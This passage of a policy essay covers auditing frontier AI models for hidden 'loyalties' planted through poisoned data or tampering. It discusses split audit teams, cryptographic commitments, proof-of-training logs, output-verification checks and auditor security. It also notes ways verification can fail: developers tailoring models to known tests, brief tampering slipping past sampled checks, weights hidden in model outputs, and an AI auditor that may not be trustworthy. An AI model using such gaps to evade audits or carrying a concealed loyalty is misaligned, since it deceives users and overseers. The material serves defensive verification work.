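| Home-government institute | **Independent:** leaders will usually cooperate | **Lacks access:** leaders can refuse | **Conflicted:** it answers to the suspect | **Independent:** it may also have useful intelligence |
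| Foreign institute or regulator | **Independent:** no tie to the culprit | **Lacks access**, unless it can compel answers, as the EU's AI Office can | **Lacks access:** the suspect can forbid sharing | **Independent**, unless its own government is the suspect |
| Private evaluator | **Independent:** leaders want the culprit caught | **Conflicted:** it needs the leaders' permission to return | **Lacks access:** it can't see classified versions | **Independent**, but without secret intelligence |
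| Academic group | **Independent**, but slow | **Lacks access:** it has no right to training records | **Lacks access:** it can't see classified versions | **Lacks access:** developers may not trust its security |
| International body | **Lacks access:** no treaty lets it in | **Lacks access:** leaders needn't admit it | **Lacks access:** the suspect controls entry | **Conflicted:** the suspect may be a member |

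When the suspect is the home government, no auditor is both independent and well placed. The legislative evaluator proposed by the Foundation for American Innovation would fill that gap. When the suspects are company leaders, adding a home institute to a private evaluator achieves little, because the company can stop both by refusing access. A private evaluator and the AI Office are a better pair, because the evaluator can notice things inside the company and the AI Office can demand documents if the company ends the evaluator's visit.

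Nobody knows in advance which suspect is guilty, so the auditors have to be chosen to cover all four.

### One way to divide the work

A body independent of both the developers and the executive branch could assign two audit teams to each frontier developer and pay them from a compulsory levy. As with random assignment in Gujarat, the developer couldn't choose a lenient auditor.

One team examines the training data, the code, the reward signals and the change logs. It looks for instructions or examples that favour somebody, and finds out who put them there. Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing "significantly underdeveloped", because many filters that catch poisoned data in controlled tests remove too much harmless data at full scale. The team would have to spend much of its time checking flagged files that turn out to be harmless.

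The other team examines the weights and checkpoints, tests the model's behaviour and confirms that the public gets the same model. It also retrains copies of the model to expose hidden behaviour.

The data team reports to an evaluator that works for the legislature, and the model team reports to a regulator outside the home government's control, such as the AI Office for models sold in Europe. Both teams can publish. A budget threat in Washington might then stop one report but not the other. An American gag order could still cover both teams if they worked in the United States, so at least some of the model team should work abroad, using evidence that the developer can lawfully send there.

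For AAL-4, their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues also want several independently selected teams with "no shared dependencies", but they would give every team full access to the organisation. Splitting the evidence between teams is safer for the developer, but it can cause both teams to miss a loyalty in the model. The data team might dismiss a strange batch of examples as a contractor's mistake, and the model team might dismiss a strange answer as chance.

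In an invented example, a single team with all the evidence recognises a loyalty 60% of the time, which gives the same 0.39 chance of a public report as before. Splitting the evidence between two teams whose failures are unrelated raises the chance of at least one report to 0.45 if each team recognises the loyalty 40% of the time, but lowers it to 0.35 if each recognises it only 30% of the time.

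The teams can recover some of this loss by sharing what they learn after each has deposited a sealed copy of its findings with its own authority. They would then meet, exchange leads and investigate further. The sealed copies preserve their separate judgements, so nobody can quietly persuade a colleague to drop an awkward finding.

After the reports are finished, the assigning body picks one audit in five for another auditor to repeat, so no team knows beforehand whether its audit will be repeated. The second auditor would probably catch a team that had skipped work or ignored an obvious clue, but it could miss a well-hidden loyalty for the same reasons as the first.

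The cost of dividing an audit between two teams is manageable. Suppose a single full audit needs ten people and $4 million a year, which fits Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million for their higher levels. If each team needs 60% of those resources, because some work overlaps, and repeats add a fifth to that, the total is about 14 people and just under $6 million per developer. Auditing five developers would take about 70 specialists.

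Finding those people would be harder, given how small the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are. If the same few experts moved between all the teams, the teams would again share a common cause of failure, which the design was meant to remove. It would be better to start with one or two developers and train more auditors than to staff every team from the same small group.

Exchanging findings might also add a month, a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months. The teams could shorten the delay by working while the model trains, and repeat audits could follow the release. Dividing the audit would create a security risk because more outsiders would know some of the developer's secrets, although few would know all of them.

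### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can reduce how much readers have to trust the developer and its auditors. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that a developer computes from a file and a random number. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the developer can't later present a different file that matches it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commitment to a model's weights prevents a developer from passing an audit with one model and selling another.

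In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use commitments to stop a developer from tailoring its model to the tests. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then reveals the test questions. The developer answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced a given score. For the operations they measured, the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in under half a second. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model or on what data.

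A valid proof can also be misleading. Luck and colleagues examined nine schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy and fairness, and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography worked, but a developer who knew the test data in advance could pass and still sell a model that behaved differently on fresh data. Their remedy is to test on new data that is independent of the model and its training. The second auditor in the divided audit would therefore need new questions, because the developer may have learned the old ones.

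Some schemes also try to prove facts about training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and later answers auditors' queries without showing them the files. An auditor might ask how many training examples mention a particular minister.

Proving a full training run this way would currently take too long for a frontier model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and a full training run has many steps.

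### Proof of training data

A cheaper approach is to record the training and check a sample. The idea goes back to proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues, 2021), in which the developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the training to see whether it gets nearly the same result. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that a cheat could produce records that pass this check for less than honest training costs. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried a statistical test that relies on models briefly memorizing the data they have just been trained on. The test is poor at detecting extra, undeclared data, which someone might use to add a loyalty.

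*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports better results. At every training step, its software adds a quick fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data to a signed record. It then repeats about 1% of the steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or swapped in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. Training took at most 19% longer.

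The tests used small models and spread the tampering evenly through training. The method also assumes that the developer can't forge the program that signs the record. If repeating 1% of steps were the only safeguard, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 altered steps, but only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten. An auditor worried about brief tampering should ask for more frequent checks.

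A proof of training data would show the data team that the files it read were the ones the developer used, but even a perfect proof wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the developer's leaders had put in the declared data.

### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash of everything before it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training log of this kind, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text:

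hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

Each entry lists the documents used in a step and includes a commitment to the updated weights. If somebody later alters entry 500, its hash and every hash after it change. An auditor who holds an earlier copy of the final hash will see the mismatch. The auditor also checks that the dataset matches its commitment, that the first and last weights are the expected ones, and that the recorded test results are consistent with the other entries.

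A log can be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a register of 3,413 web addresses. The hashes were correct for what the software had read, but at 82 of the addresses it may have read only the beginning of the page. They want every important record to show what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the software finished reading. A developer's log would then have to list any training runs left out of it.

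### Checking the deployed model

Comparing hashes works only if the auditor can see the file the developer's computers are running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the model's answers instead. A model chooses its words partly at random, but the choices are almost fully predictable if the auditor knows the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. The auditor puts the answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same words. Within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), this method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly.

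An auditor needs the weights and the random seeds to compare a model's outputs with those of a trusted copy, so ordinary users can't check a closed model. A substitute model with a narrow loyalty might differ only when asked about one politician and match the trusted copy on nearly everything else, so the auditor also has to sample politically sensitive conversations.

Secure hardware could let users check for themselves that an audited model is answering their questions. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues put a model and an auditor's tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs the test result and the model's hash for a public log. When a user later asks a question, the hardware can sign a statement that the audited model answered it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026)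 applies a similar approach to fine-tuning by repeating selected parts of the calculation inside secure hardware.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters at 21.7 times the cost of ordinary AI chips. They expect newer chips with built-in secure hardware to reduce this to about five times. Users would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have already found ways to attack such hardware. If every auditor relied on one company's chips, a flaw in them would be another shared cause of failure.

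### Theft, leaks and tampering by auditors

An auditor with full access to a model could steal it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn of model theft and manipulation during remote evaluations, particularly by states. An auditor may not even need a copy of the weights, since someone who can see a model's internal activity may be able to reconstruct parts of it, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

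In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises but considered them unfeasible. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, so developers can evidently arrange such evaluations.

Read-only access lets auditors open files and run tests without changing the originals. This protects the developer from an auditor who wants to plant a loyalty or fabricate evidence of one, and it protects an honest auditor from being accused of either. The model team would do any retraining on a temporary copy on the developer's computers and delete it afterwards. Comparing the original's hash before and after the audit would confirm that nobody had altered it.

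Under a two-person rule, sensitive actions such as exporting a file or unlocking an archive require two people. They should come from different audit teams. If one had to be an employee of the developer, the developer could block access to evidence against it. The rule prevents theft by one person but not by two working together, and it slows everyone down, so it should apply only to the riskiest actions.

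A supervised site is an offline room with guards who check devices, the same kind of room that a university consortium would need. Even a simple limit on exports protects the weights well. If auditors could take out ten megabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 270 years.

Thieves could also hide weights inside a model's ordinary answers, which have to leave the developer's servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use much the same check as *DiFR* to look for answers that the model was unlikely to have written. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They designed the check for a developer's servers, but it could also screen the transcripts that auditors take away.

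An auditor could still remember a training method and tell a rival. The risk is greatest when one organisation audits several developers, as METR does. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, where the people who see confidential information stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. An audit organisation could assign separate staff to each developer and make them wait before moving to another.

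Security measures can also compromise the audit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that developers may want to monitor evaluators to make sure they stay within the agreed limits. But a guilty chief executive who saw a list of the auditor's searches would learn what the auditor suspected. The assigning body should supervise the site and keep that list, and the developer should see it only if there is evidence of theft.

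Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments where the developer can't observe the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using software and secure hardware, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

Eventually an AI system might read the most sensitive records and release only its conclusion, so no human auditor would have secrets to leak. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this was one to four years away, and warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy. For a loyalty audit, that system would need its own audit first, preferably by people who had no part in building it.
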